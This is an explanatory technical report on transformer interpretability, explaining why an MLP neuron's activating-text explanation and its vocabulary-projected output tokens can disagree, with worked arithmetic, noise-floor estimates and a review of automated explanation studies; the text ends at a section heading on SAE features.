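# Why a neuron's input explanation and its top output tokens can disagree

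## What does a neuron in a transformer read, and what does it write?

Large language models such as GPT, Llama and Gemma are transformers, neural networks that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Part of that computation runs through small units called neurons. Researchers commonly describe what a neuron does in two ways. They can collect the text that the neuron responds to most strongly and summarize what the examples have in common. This summary is the neuron's input explanation, and another language model now usually writes it. They can also list the words that the neuron's output makes more likely, which gives the output-token list.

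A neuron's input explanation and its top output tokens often disagree. For example, a hypothetical neuron might fire on text about grief, such as eulogies and letters of condolence, while its top output tokens are "smile", "cheerful" and "delight". Someone could label it a sadness neuron from the input examples alone, or a happiness neuron from the output tokens alone.

The arithmetic of a transformer doesn't require a neuron to pass along whatever it detects, so the neuron's input explanation and its top output tokens can disagree even when both are correct. Sometimes, though, the disagreement does come from a mistake.

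### The residual stream and the logits

A model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes what follows as a series of additions. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. Each block of layers has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier positions, followed by an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron; some papers write "feed-forward network"), which processes each position on its own.

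A neuron in an MLP layer receives only the stream vector at one position, not the text. By the middle of the model, attention layers may have moved a good deal of information about the widow into the vector at "wardrobe", so a neuron can fire on grief there even though the token isn't sad.

After the last block, the model multiplies the stream vector by the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, which is the dot product of the final stream vector and that token's unembedding vector (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If a token's logit rises by 2, its probability relative to that of any token whose logit hasn't changed is multiplied by e², about 7.4.

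Because the final vector is a sum, the logits are a sum too. Ferrando and colleagues write them out as one contribution from the token's own starting vector, one from each attention head and one from each MLP layer, and the same split works down to the single neuron. Multiply a neuron's output vector by the unembedding, ignore everything the later layers do, and the highest scores are the output-token list. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, show a neuron whose list consists of years: it raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050. The bottom of the ranking carries information as well, and Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, take the lowest-scoring tokens as the ones the neuron suppresses. (Real models also rescale the stream before each layer and before the unembedding.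 The formulas below leave this out, and the split into contributions is exact only if one holds the scale fixed.)

### One neuron's share of an MLP layer

The plain MLP layer has two matrices with a simple function f between them:

MLP(x) = W_out f(W_in x)

Here x is the stream vector at one position. Each row of W_in is the reading vector w_in of one neuron. The layer takes the dot product of each reading vector with x, and f then acts on every result separately. In the original transformer f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone; GPT-2 uses a smoother relative called GELU. What comes out is the neuron's activation, a single number a = f(w_in · x). Each column of W_out is the output vector w_out of one neuron. The whole layer is then the activations times the output vectors, added up over all n neurons:

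MLP(x) = a₁ w_out,1 + a₂ w_out,2 + … + aₙ w_out,n

A neuron reads the residual stream by taking a dot product with it, and writes by adding a multiple of its output vector to it. In a trained model the output vector is the same for every token, so the neuron always writes along the same line, and the input determines only the multiple, which is the neuron's activation.

Papers use several names for a neuron's reading vector and output vector. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses "key" and "value", after an older comparison between MLP layers and a lookup memory. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) use "reader" and "writer" in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*.

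The function f also makes it sensible to talk about single neurons. Without f, the layer would reduce to W_out W_in x, and we could rotate the intermediate numbers in any way, undo the rotation in W_out, and have the same layer with completely different "neurons". Because f acts on each number separately, we can no longer undo an arbitrary rotation this way, and Ferrando and colleagues argue that single neurons are therefore more likely to mean something on their own. Some clearly do, and Gurnee and colleagues catalogue a GPT-2 neuron that fires when the previous token contains a comma and another that fires in medical text.

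Most current models use a gated version of the layer, which has a third matrix:

MLP(x) = W_out (f(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_in x))

A gated neuron has two reading vectors, the gate and the linear input, and its activation is f(w_gate · x) times (w_in · x). Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several kinds of gated layer in T5, a Google model that fills in missing stretches of text. Gated layers have three weight matrices instead of two, so he cut each layer from 3,072 neurons to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters the same. Log-perplexity on held-out text, a measure of prediction error, was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.633 with the best gated variant. He offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) attempts an explanation and describes gated layers as the norm, with Gemma and Qwen as examples. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in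 *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, likewise report that open-source language models have widely adopted them.

A gated neuron has two reading vectors, which makes what it reads harder to summarize. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the weights of neurons in 12 gated models. They used the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. For most neurons, the cosine between the two reading vectors was close to 0, so most neurons read two different directions from the stream at once.

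A neuron's two reading vectors can be orthogonal and still test for the same concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron with these reading vectors in effect checks for (1, 1) twice, and it activates positively on a smaller region than it would if both vectors were the same. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. A gated activation can also be strongly negative, when the gate is high and w_in · x is below zero. The neuron then subtracts its output vector, which lowers the scores of the tokens at the top of its list.

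### Four neurons with one reading vector

Small numbers make the separation between reading and writing plain. Let the stream have four coordinates, and let the first one track grief. The neuron is a plain one with ReLU:

w_in = (1, 0, 0, 0), w_out = (0, 0, 1, 0), x = (2, 1, 0, 0)

The dot product of w_in with x is 2, and ReLU leaves it at 2. The neuron therefore adds 2 × (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 2, 0) to the stream, which becomes (2, 1, 2, 0). Suppose the unembedding vectors are (0, 0, 1, 0) for "smile" and (1, 0, 0, 0) for "sorrow". The neuron then raises the logit of "smile" from 0 to 2 and leaves the logit of "sorrow" at 2. Like the grief neuron, this simplified one responds to the grief coordinate and raises "smile" without changing the grief coordinate.

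Now keep w_in and x as they are and change only the output vector.

| Output vector | Stream afterwards | Change in logit of "smile" | Change in logit of "sorrow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 2, 0) | +2 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | +2 |
| (−1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | −2 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 |

All four neurons fire equally strongly on the same inputs, so an explanation based on their activations would be the same for all four, but their effects differ. One raises the logit for "smile", one strengthens the grief signal that activated it, and one erases that signal. The neuron in the last row writes to a coordinate that neither word uses, so it changes neither logit. Its output can affect these two words only if a later layer reads that coordinate.

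### What training does to the pair

A neuron's reading vector w_in and output vector w_out are separate parameters, so any relation between them has to come from training. Oh and colleagues point out that the two vectors start as independent random draws, so their cosine similarity is initially as likely to be positive as negative.

Training then adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces prediction error. For an output vector, the adjustment from a given position is proportional to the neuron's activation there, so positions with zero activation contribute nothing. Almost all updates to the grief neuron's output vector therefore come from grief text, and they move the vector towards whatever addition to the stream improves predictions there. That addition could represent more grief, but it could equally be something else that helps. The training signal has no separate term that rewards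 a match between the neuron's input and output vectors.

Oh and colleagues have direct evidence that the pairing is learned. They trained small models without gates, the largest with 405 million parameters, and computed a score for how the reading and output vectors in a layer line up. Then they shuffled which output vector was paired with which reading vector 999 times, recomputing the score each time. Every trained model scored higher than all of its shuffled versions, while untrained models scored within the range of their shuffled versions.

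In a second experiment they actually carried out the shuffle, at one of four points during training, and then resumed training on the same data. The reading vectors hardly turned, while the output vectors moved back towards the ones that the same reading vectors had in an undisturbed run. After the three earlier shuffles, the prediction error returned to normal, but the output vectors recovered only partially, reaching a cosine of about one half with their counterparts. What a neuron reads therefore influences what it learns to write but doesn't determine it, since a layer with noticeably different pairs predicted just as well. Whether the same holds in large gated models is a separate question.

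A neuron's output vector rarely seems to be an exact copy of its reading vector. Gurnee and colleagues measured the cosine between the two in three small models, two GPT-2 models and Pythia-160M, and found that it stayed roughly between −0.8 and 0.8. They could not explain these limits. Even at a cosine of 0.8, an output vector of length 1 has a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to the reading vector, in a direction the neuron doesn't read.

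### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

The example used a single "grief coordinate" for simplicity. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property that a model represents, and they usually take a feature to be a direction in the model's activation space. That direction need not line up with any single coordinate or neuron. The word has no agreed definition, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They lean towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron", which they admit is slightly circular.

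A polysemantic neuron activates on several unrelated kinds of input, such as grief, tax law and the letter Q. Elhage and colleagues write that in large language models it seems rare for a neuron to correspond to one clean feature. An input explanation that names only one topic may therefore cover only part of what such a neuron responds to.

Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, others appear faintly active too. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks on artificial data, and said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real models.

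### Where the cheerful words could come from

Several different things could give the grief neuron its list, and more than one may be at work in the same neuron.

- The neuron may detect a context and promote what tends to come next in it, much as Gerstner and Schütze imagine a neuron that detects "Ireland" and writes "Dublin"; letters of condolence do, after all, mention the smile of the person who died.
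- It may be a depletion neuron, one whose output vector points against a direction it detects, so that it takes grief out of the stream and the cheerful words rise as a by-product.
- Superposition may be to blame, if the neuron writes a feature that has nothing to do with cheerfulness but whose direction overlaps with the unembedding vectors of "smile" and "delight".
- Later layers may read the output as a signal for some further step, in which case its direct push on "smile" is beside the point.
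- The neuron may do its work as one of many, and the cheerful part of its output may cancel once the others have added theirs.
- Or one of the descriptions may simply be bad, because the examples missed most of what activates the neuron, or because the list puts words to a vector that no words fit.

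## How are the two descriptions of a neuron made, and where does each go wrong?

A bad description can be mistaken for any of the other causes on that list, so it makes sense to rule it out first. That requires knowing how researchers make the input explanation and the output-token list.

### From excerpts to an explanation

Researchers used to write input explanations by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write them instead. They applied their method to all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) still describes it as the dominant framework. The method has four steps.

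1. Run GPT-2 XL over a large sample of text and record the neuron's activation at every token. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, put the sample at 50,000 excerpts, of which only the top 20 go on to the next step.
2. Show GPT-4 those excerpts, with each token's activation rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and ask for a short phrase describing what the neuron fires on.
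3. Give another copy of GPT-4 the phrase and some excerpts without their activations, and have it guess the activation at each token. It assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and the guess is the weighted average. Half on 6 and half on 8 gives 7.
4. Compute the correlation between the guessed activations and the real ones. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect proportion, and a score near 0 means that the phrase was no help.

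Steps 3 and 4 together are called simulation scoring. Scoring uses five excerpts with top activations and five random ones, because most neurons fire too rarely for random text alone to be informative.

Bills and colleagues also devised a score that uses the model's predictions but takes more compute. They replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measure how much GPT-2 XL's next-token probabilities change. They then repeat the measurement with the neuron's activation set to its average at every token.

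ablation score = 1 − (shift with simulated activations) / (shift with average activation)

A perfect simulation changes nothing and scores 1, while a simulation no better than the constant average scores 0. Atkinson and Feucht report that correlation was a reasonable proxy for this score, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation. Neither score measures whether a claim about what the neuron writes is correct, because the output vector stays the same in every run and only the number that multiplies it changes.

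Bills and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the vast majority of their explanations scored badly, though over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for layer 10. Scores fell with depth, which makes the two descriptions harder to compare in GPT-2, because Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with clear output-token lists become common only in the second half of the model.

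### Later pipelines

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce, 2024) changed most of the steps and described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at about $0.046 per neuron. Neurons in this model are gated, so their activations can be strongly negative, and Choi and colleagues collected the most positive and the most negative excerpts separately. They marked the strongly activated tokens within the text, where Bills and colleagues had put a number beside every token. For each neuron and sign, the explainer wrote 25 candidate descriptions, and Choi and colleagues kept the one with the highest simulation score.

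Candidate descriptions of the same neuron can differ greatly. For one neuron in the last layer, a description about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Someone who had asked the explainer for only one description could easily have received the low-scoring one.

On 100 neurons, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and those of a human expert 0.55. The simulator behind these figures was a small model that Choi and colleagues had trained on descriptions from a similar explainer, which might favour the automated ones. They therefore scored everything again with an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the simulator. The automated descriptions still won, but the averages dropped to 0.38 and 0.34. A simulation score thus depends heavily on the simulator as well as on the description. (Choi and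 colleagues quote an average of 0.151 for Bills and colleagues, but with a different model and different text the figures aren't directly comparable.)

Scores here fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, so the steady decline with depth in GPT-2 XL isn't a general rule.

Some newer pipelines write several descriptions of a neuron instead of a single phrase. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks a first explanation into separate meanings and revises them according to how strongly the neuron activates. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a method that samples excerpts from the top 1 percent of activations, sorts them into five clusters and writes one description per cluster. Both approaches suit polysemantic neurons better than a single phrase does, but they still start from text that activates the neuron strongly.

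### The top of the range isn't the whole range

The top twenty excerpts out of 50,000 are 0.04 percent of the sample. They may be enough to describe a neuron that is active only on one topic, but most neurons in GPT-2 don't seem to be like that. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the value that enters each neuron's activation function over 100 million tokens. In the small minority of neurons that recur across separately trained models, this value is usually negative and occasionally very high. In the rest, it usually follows roughly a bell curve. A bell curve has no gap between the top excerpts and everything else, so an explanation like "fires on grief" may describe only the high end of a scale on which all text has some value.

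Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour they want to understand sometimes depends on weaker activations, which their descriptions may not cover. They found "bible" neurons that were active on text with nothing biblical in it.

Avrahamy and colleagues measured how quickly such descriptions become less accurate as activation falls. They wrote competing descriptions of 150 neurons in the same Llama model by splitting the neurons' reading vectors into simpler directions and describing each one. A language model judged which description better explained an excerpt. For excerpts that ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, it chose the new descriptions over those of Choi and colleagues in 63 to 69 percent of comparisons. Those excerpts are still near the top of the activation range, so it remains unknown how well either kind of description explains middling activations, which are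 far more common.

### Another dataset, another explanation

The top excerpts also depend on which text the researchers searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran Google's unmodified BERT model on about 625,000 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and a set of novels. For each neuron, they took the ten sentences from each collection that activated it most.

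For example, neuron 221's top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences were about events on a particular date, such as an air battle in September 1940. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each pattern would make a good input explanation on its own.

Two annotators then read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a neuron, a random direction in the model's activation space or a random draw of sentences.

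| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron's top activations | 25 | 80% |
| A random direction's top activations | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Across the four collections, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The row for random directions is more troubling because nobody trained these directions for any purpose, yet they produced readable patterns as often as neurons did. A coherent set of top excerpts is therefore weak evidence that a neuron stands for anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect mainly to geometry. Similar sentences lie close together in the model's activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be similar. Each collection also occupies its own region of that space, with different sentences at the edge.

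The "neurons" in this study are single coordinates of a vector that BERT computes for the whole sentence, not units in an MLP layer. An MLP neuron's value passes through the function f, which makes the neuron more likely to mean something on its own, so the study's percentages may not apply to MLP neurons. Checking the explanation on another collection of text is still an easy remedy.

### An expected word isn't in the text

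A neuron in a GPT-style model can't respond to the next token, which isn't in the input yet, but it can respond to a prediction of that token if the residual stream already contains one. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that lower the logits of years and fire far more often when the next token is a year. They guess that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain.

Suppose a neuron's top output tokens are years, and its top excerpts have highlighted tokens in phrases like "she was born in" or "the company has traded since". An explainer that summarizes what the highlighted text has in common may well produce "prepositions in biographical text". That description would be accurate but incomplete, and it would seem unrelated to years.

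The usual instructions can make this worse. The prompt in *ADAG* (2026), a system that writes descriptions for parts of a model, prohibits explanations that depend on words after the activating one. This rule is right about what causes the activation, but it discourages the explainer from answering "places where a year is likely to come next". *ADAG* partly compensates with a second prompt for the output side, which lists possible continuations and the neuron's contribution to each. Bills and colleagues also tried next-token explanations as an alternative to their main method.

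Even a perfect description of the visible text does not determine what the neuron outputs, as with the four neurons that shared one reading vector. In an example from OpenAI, a neuron that fires on full stops could be helping the model predict a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences.

### How often high-scoring explanations are wrong

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it works to trust only the explanations with high simulation scores. The paper reports that about 1,700 of the GPT-2 XL explanations, or about 0.6 percent of the total, scored at least 0.8. The researchers drew 300 of these at random.

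The observational test treats an explanation as a literal claim that the neuron fires on everything the explanation covers and on nothing else. For each explanation, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and wrote a sentence containing each one. A second set of sentences contained strings that do activate the neuron, and the language model judged whether the explanation covered those strings.

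- Precision was 0.64, so the neuron stayed inactive on 36 percent of the strings that its explanation covered.
- Recall was 0.50, so half of the strings that activated the neuron fell outside its explanation.

One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The explanations had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.56, compared with 0 when Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons. The explanations do carry information, but these results cover only the best 0.6 percent of them.

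The test counted any activation above zero as firing, so an explanation that correctly described only the strong activations would lose recall. Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the simulation score, but every explanation in the sample had a simulation score between 0.8 and 1. Even a useful score could show little correlation over so narrow a range.

They also let a wrong explanation get a high score. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the mistake shows only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent. In the other 99.5 percent of cases, the score can be perfect even though the neuron fires on only one of the two years in the explanation. EleutherAI,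 a research group that has tried several alternative scores, likewise describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall and random counterexamples as a weak test of precision.

The interventional test checks whether the model uses the neuron for the concept in its explanation. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with the next year. The experimenter runs the model on the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023, and copies the neuron's activation from that run into the 2023 run. If the answer changes to 2001, the neuron carries the year. Huang and colleagues built tasks of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover 27 percent of all explanations. They swapped the activations of whole groups of neurons at once, choosing each group by explanation score, by how well the activations matched the concept's tokens, or at random.

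Groups of neurons picked by explanation score did about as well as random groups on every task except those with numbers, and even on those they did much worse than the groups picked by activation. No single neuron changed the model's answer on any task.

A failure in this test could mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right about the input but the neuron writes something this task doesn't use, which is the mismatch this report covers. The groups picked by activation help to separate these possibilities, because those neurons do respond to the concept and swapping them did change the answers. So at least part of the failure must come from the explanations.

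Loosely worded explanations are also hard to compare with output tokens. More than 30 percent of the explanations from Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". If that neuron's top output token is "oven", readers will disagree about whether it matches the explanation.

### Reading an output vector as tokens

The output-token list requires no text and no second language model. Researchers make it by vocabulary projection, their term for multiplying a vector by the unembedding matrix U:

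z = w_out U

Here z holds the scores of all the tokens. The operation works on any vector that lives in the same space as the residual stream, so researchers apply it to reading vectors too. (Avrahamy and colleagues cite earlier work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues in which a description based on both activating text and vocabulary projections beat one based on either alone.)

Each score is a dot product, so it splits into two lengths and a cosine. For a token t with unembedding vector u_t:

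z_t = |w_out| × |u_t| × cos(w_out, u_t)

The neuron's direct effect on the token's logit is its activation times z_t. Most of the list's faults follow from these formulas.

A ranked list doesn't show how large the scores are, so the same list can accompany a large effect or a small one. Suppose the grief neuron has an activation of 5 and "smile" is at the top of its list. If the score of "smile" is 0.4, its logit rises by 2 and its odds relative to an unaffected token are multiplied by about 7.4. If the score is 0.02, the logit rises by 0.1 and the odds go up by about 10 percent.

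The length |u_t| doesn't depend on the neuron, so a token with a very long unembedding vector can score highly on the lists of many unrelated neurons. Avrahamy and colleagues had this problem with "glitch tokens", vocabulary entries that almost never appeared in training and whose vectors can have extreme lengths. Their search for meaningful directions kept converging on these tokens, so they excluded them. Ranking by cosine instead of raw score removes the effect of length.

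The list also leaves out the final normalisation, which divides the stream vector by a measure of its spread before the unembedding. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that works almost entirely through this step. Its output vector is one of the longest in the model, but it is almost at right angles to the unembedding vectors, and its scores vary less across the vocabulary than those of any other neuron. It is strange that training produced such a neuron in the last layer, where there is no later layer for it to affect. When they artificially raised its activation, the divisor in the normalisation grew sharply and all the logits moved closer together, while the ranking of the correct next token hardly changed.

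Suppose "smile" has a logit of 4 and "sorrow" a logit of 2, so that "smile" is 7.4 times as likely. If the neuron doubles the divisor, the logits become 2 and 1, and "smile" is only 2.7 times as likely. The neuron has made the model less confident. Gurnee and colleagues call this an entropy neuron. Its output-token list would not show this effect, because the neuron's scores for all tokens are tiny and the list would contain whichever tokens happened to rank highest.

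### How high a token can score by chance

Every vector has a top token, even a vector of random numbers. A list of top tokens therefore needs a baseline, which is how close the top token would be if the vector were unrelated to the vocabulary.

If two vectors of length 1 point in random directions in d dimensions, we can rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

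So a typical token is almost at right angles to a random vector. But the list shows only the tokens with the highest cosines out of about 128,000. The cosines closely follow a bell curve, and the largest of N independent draws from a bell curve is typically somewhat less than √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. For N = 128,000, that formula gives about 4.85, and a more exact estimate of the typical maximum is 4.4. The standard deviation is 1/64, so the highest cosine is roughly 0.07.

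That is the noise floor for the top token, and the floor for the fiftieth token is still about 0.05. Narrower models have a higher floor. For GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, the same calculation gives a top cosine of about 0.15. A top cosine of 0.12 is therefore well above chance in Llama-3.1-8B but not in GPT-2 small.

Real tokens aren't independent. The vectors for "smile", "smiles" and "Smile" presumably lie close together, so a random vector that lands near one of them lands near all three. This tends to lower the noise floor a little, because there are fewer separate chances of a high score. But it can also make a meaningless list look as if it had a theme, much as random directions in BERT produced coherent sets of sentences. A trained output vector isn't random either, and its scores may exceed 0.07 merely because it shares a few heavily used directions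 with much of the vocabulary. A safer baseline is to put the output vectors of many other neurons from the same layer through the same unembedding and see whether this neuron's list stands out.

### Kurtosis as a check

The top cosine uses only one token. Kurtosis uses all of them and measures how heavy the tails of the scores are, in other words how far a few tokens stand apart from the rest. To compute it, subtract the mean from every score, divide by the standard deviation, raise the result to the fourth power and take the average:

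kurtosis = average over tokens of ((z_t − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3, whatever their size. Because kurtosis uses the fourth power of each score's distance from the mean, a few extreme tokens can raise it a lot. For example, moving 50 of 128,000 bell-curve scores (0.04 percent of the vocabulary) out to 10 standard deviations raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 6.4. In Llama-3.1-8B, 10 standard deviations corresponds to a cosine of about 0.16. Moving the same 50 scores to 4 standard deviations, where the top tokens of a random vector already lie, raises it only to about 3.1.

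Gurnee and colleagues used kurtosis to sort GPT-2's neurons. When kurtosis is high, the skew (whether the longer tail is on the positive or negative side) shows whether the neuron mainly promotes or suppresses the tokens it affects most. The neuron that promotes years and another that suppresses tokens containing an open parenthesis both have high kurtosis. An ordinary output-token list omits the tokens that the second neuron suppresses.

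Avrahamy and colleagues tested kurtosis on "concept vectors", neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that others had singled out as each encoding one clear concept. The median concept vector had a higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95 percent in OLMo-7B. The test is a little circular, because earlier researchers chose these neurons partly for their readable vocabulary projections. But removing them also damages the model's knowledge of the concept, which is some independent evidence that they encode it. In a related model, OLMo-2, kurtosis rises sharply early in training, so it comes from learning rather than from an accident of the matrix.

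High kurtosis is good evidence that a neuron's list of top tokens means something, provided that the extreme tokens aren't glitch tokens. Low kurtosis is harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that divide the vocabulary in two, including one that raises nearly every token that begins with a space and lowers the others. When scores form two equal humps, their kurtosis is below 3, even though the neuron has an obvious effect on the output. Kurtosis may also be low because the neuron mixes several sets of tokens, or because it acts mainly through later layers, which is a particular problem for projections from early layers.

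### When the mismatch is in the measurement

If the grief neuron with the cheerful token list were in Llama-3.1-8B and had a top cosine of 0.06 and a kurtosis of 3.1, "smile" and "delight" would top the list only because some tokens have to rank highest. The list would not describe the neuron's output, so it would not contradict the input explanation. The same is true if the neuron acts through the final normalisation.

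If the token list is accurate, the problem may be in the input explanation. Perhaps the researchers searched a collection full of obituaries, and wedding speeches would have activated the neuron just as strongly. The neuron would then detect something broader, such as emotional occasions, and the cheerful tokens would be much less surprising. Or perhaps the neuron fires wherever a word like "smile" is likely to come next, and the top excerpts happened to be letters of condolence. In that case "grief" isn't exactly false, but the disagreement goes away once the explanation includes the expected word. In a gated neuron, the sign of the activation also needs checking, because a negative activation reverses the order of the list.

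A mismatch can also go unnoticed when the explanation is too vague. For example, "words related to emotions" would fit both the eulogies that activate the neuron and the cheerful tokens it promotes.

If a neuron's explanation fits new sentences from several collections, at both moderate and extreme activations, and its top tokens have cosines of 0.2 or more, none of these faults explains why the two descriptions disagree.

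## How often do the two descriptions disagree?

Nobody seems to have counted how many neurons pass all of these checks and still have descriptions that disagree. The closest count covers units that a second network learned from a model's activations. The two descriptions had no clear relation in 13 percent of those units, and covered different aspects of the same unit in another 23 percent. The evidence for neurons is only indirect, and comes from testing whether a description of one side (input or output) predicts the other.

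Most of this evidence comes from one paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues described the same units from the input side and the output side, then tested every description on both sides.

### Three descriptions and two tests

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 80 from each layer. The rest of their sample consists of features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), with 4,160 from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small. An SAE is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Like a neuron, each feature has an activation and an output vector, so it can be described in the same two ways.

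GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of each unit from three kinds of evidence:

- **Activating text.** This gives the usual input explanation.
- **Vocabulary projection.** The researchers applied the model's final normalisation to the output vector before projecting it, and gave GPT-4o mini the 50 highest and the 50 lowest tokens.
- **Steering.** They ran the model on 32 random passages, forced the unit's activation to a high value, and averaged the change in every token's logit. GPT-4o mini saw the 20 tokens at each end of that ranking. Unlike the projection, this captures the unit's total effect, including whatever later layers do in response.

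For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five unrelated ones. The description passed if the unit's highest activation in each sentence was, on average, higher for the first five than for the unrelated five.

The output test used steering again. The model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens while the researchers held the unit's activation at a fixed value. They used four values per prompt, two positive and two negative, each chosen to shift the next-token probabilities by a set amount, which gave 12 texts. They made two more sets of 12 by steering two other units chosen at random, then had a language model pick the set that fitted the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

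Chance also affects the input test differently for neurons and SAE features. Most neurons have some activation on almost any text, so even a useless description should pass about half the time. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most text, and if it is zero on all ten sentences, the averages tie and the description fails. A pass rate of 50 percent would therefore be almost no evidence that neuron descriptions are useful, but fairly strong evidence that SAE feature descriptions are.

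### Scores for neurons

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report these pass rates for the Llama neurons, with margins of error of one to two points:

| Description based on | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Activating text, best of many (Choi and colleagues) | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| Steering | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| All three, one after another | 84.9% | 44.6% |
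| Guessing | about 50% | 33.3% |

Input explanations predicted activations well but were barely better than guessing at identifying how a neuron affects the model's text. The better input explanations, from Choi and colleagues, scored about four points higher on the input test but only about two points higher on the output test, where the error margins overlap. Poor input explanations are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low output scores.

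It would be tempting to conclude that almost every neuron has a mismatch, but the output test is too weak for that. Suppose the judge recognizes the right texts for a share r of neurons and guesses for the rest:

score = r + (1 − r) / 3

A score of 36.9 percent then gives r = 5 percent, and 45.8 percent gives r = 19 percent. So even a description written from the neuron's own output vector helped the judge for only about one neuron in five. A likelier reason for these low values than wrong descriptions is that steering one neuron often doesn't produce text with a recognizable theme. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which may make their units harder to steer. The 5 percent doesn't show that input explanations are wrong about the output of the other 95 percent of neurons, because the same reasoning would make the output-token lists wrong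 about the output of 81 percent.

The input column is more informative. Descriptions written from the output vector, without any activating text, passed for 71.2 percent of neurons. That is well below 85.6 percent but well above half, so a neuron's output must often be related to what activates it.

However, some of this apparent agreement could come from units that suppress the concept they detect. GPT-4o mini received both the highest and the lowest tokens, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't distinguish between concepts that a unit promotes and concepts that it suppresses. Suppose that the grief neuron promotes "smile" and "delight" and suppresses "sorrow" and "mourning". GPT-4o mini might describe the two lists together as "strong emotions such as joy and grief". Sentences written from that description would activate the neuron, so the description would pass the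 input test even though the neuron suppresses words about grief.

### Scores for SAE features

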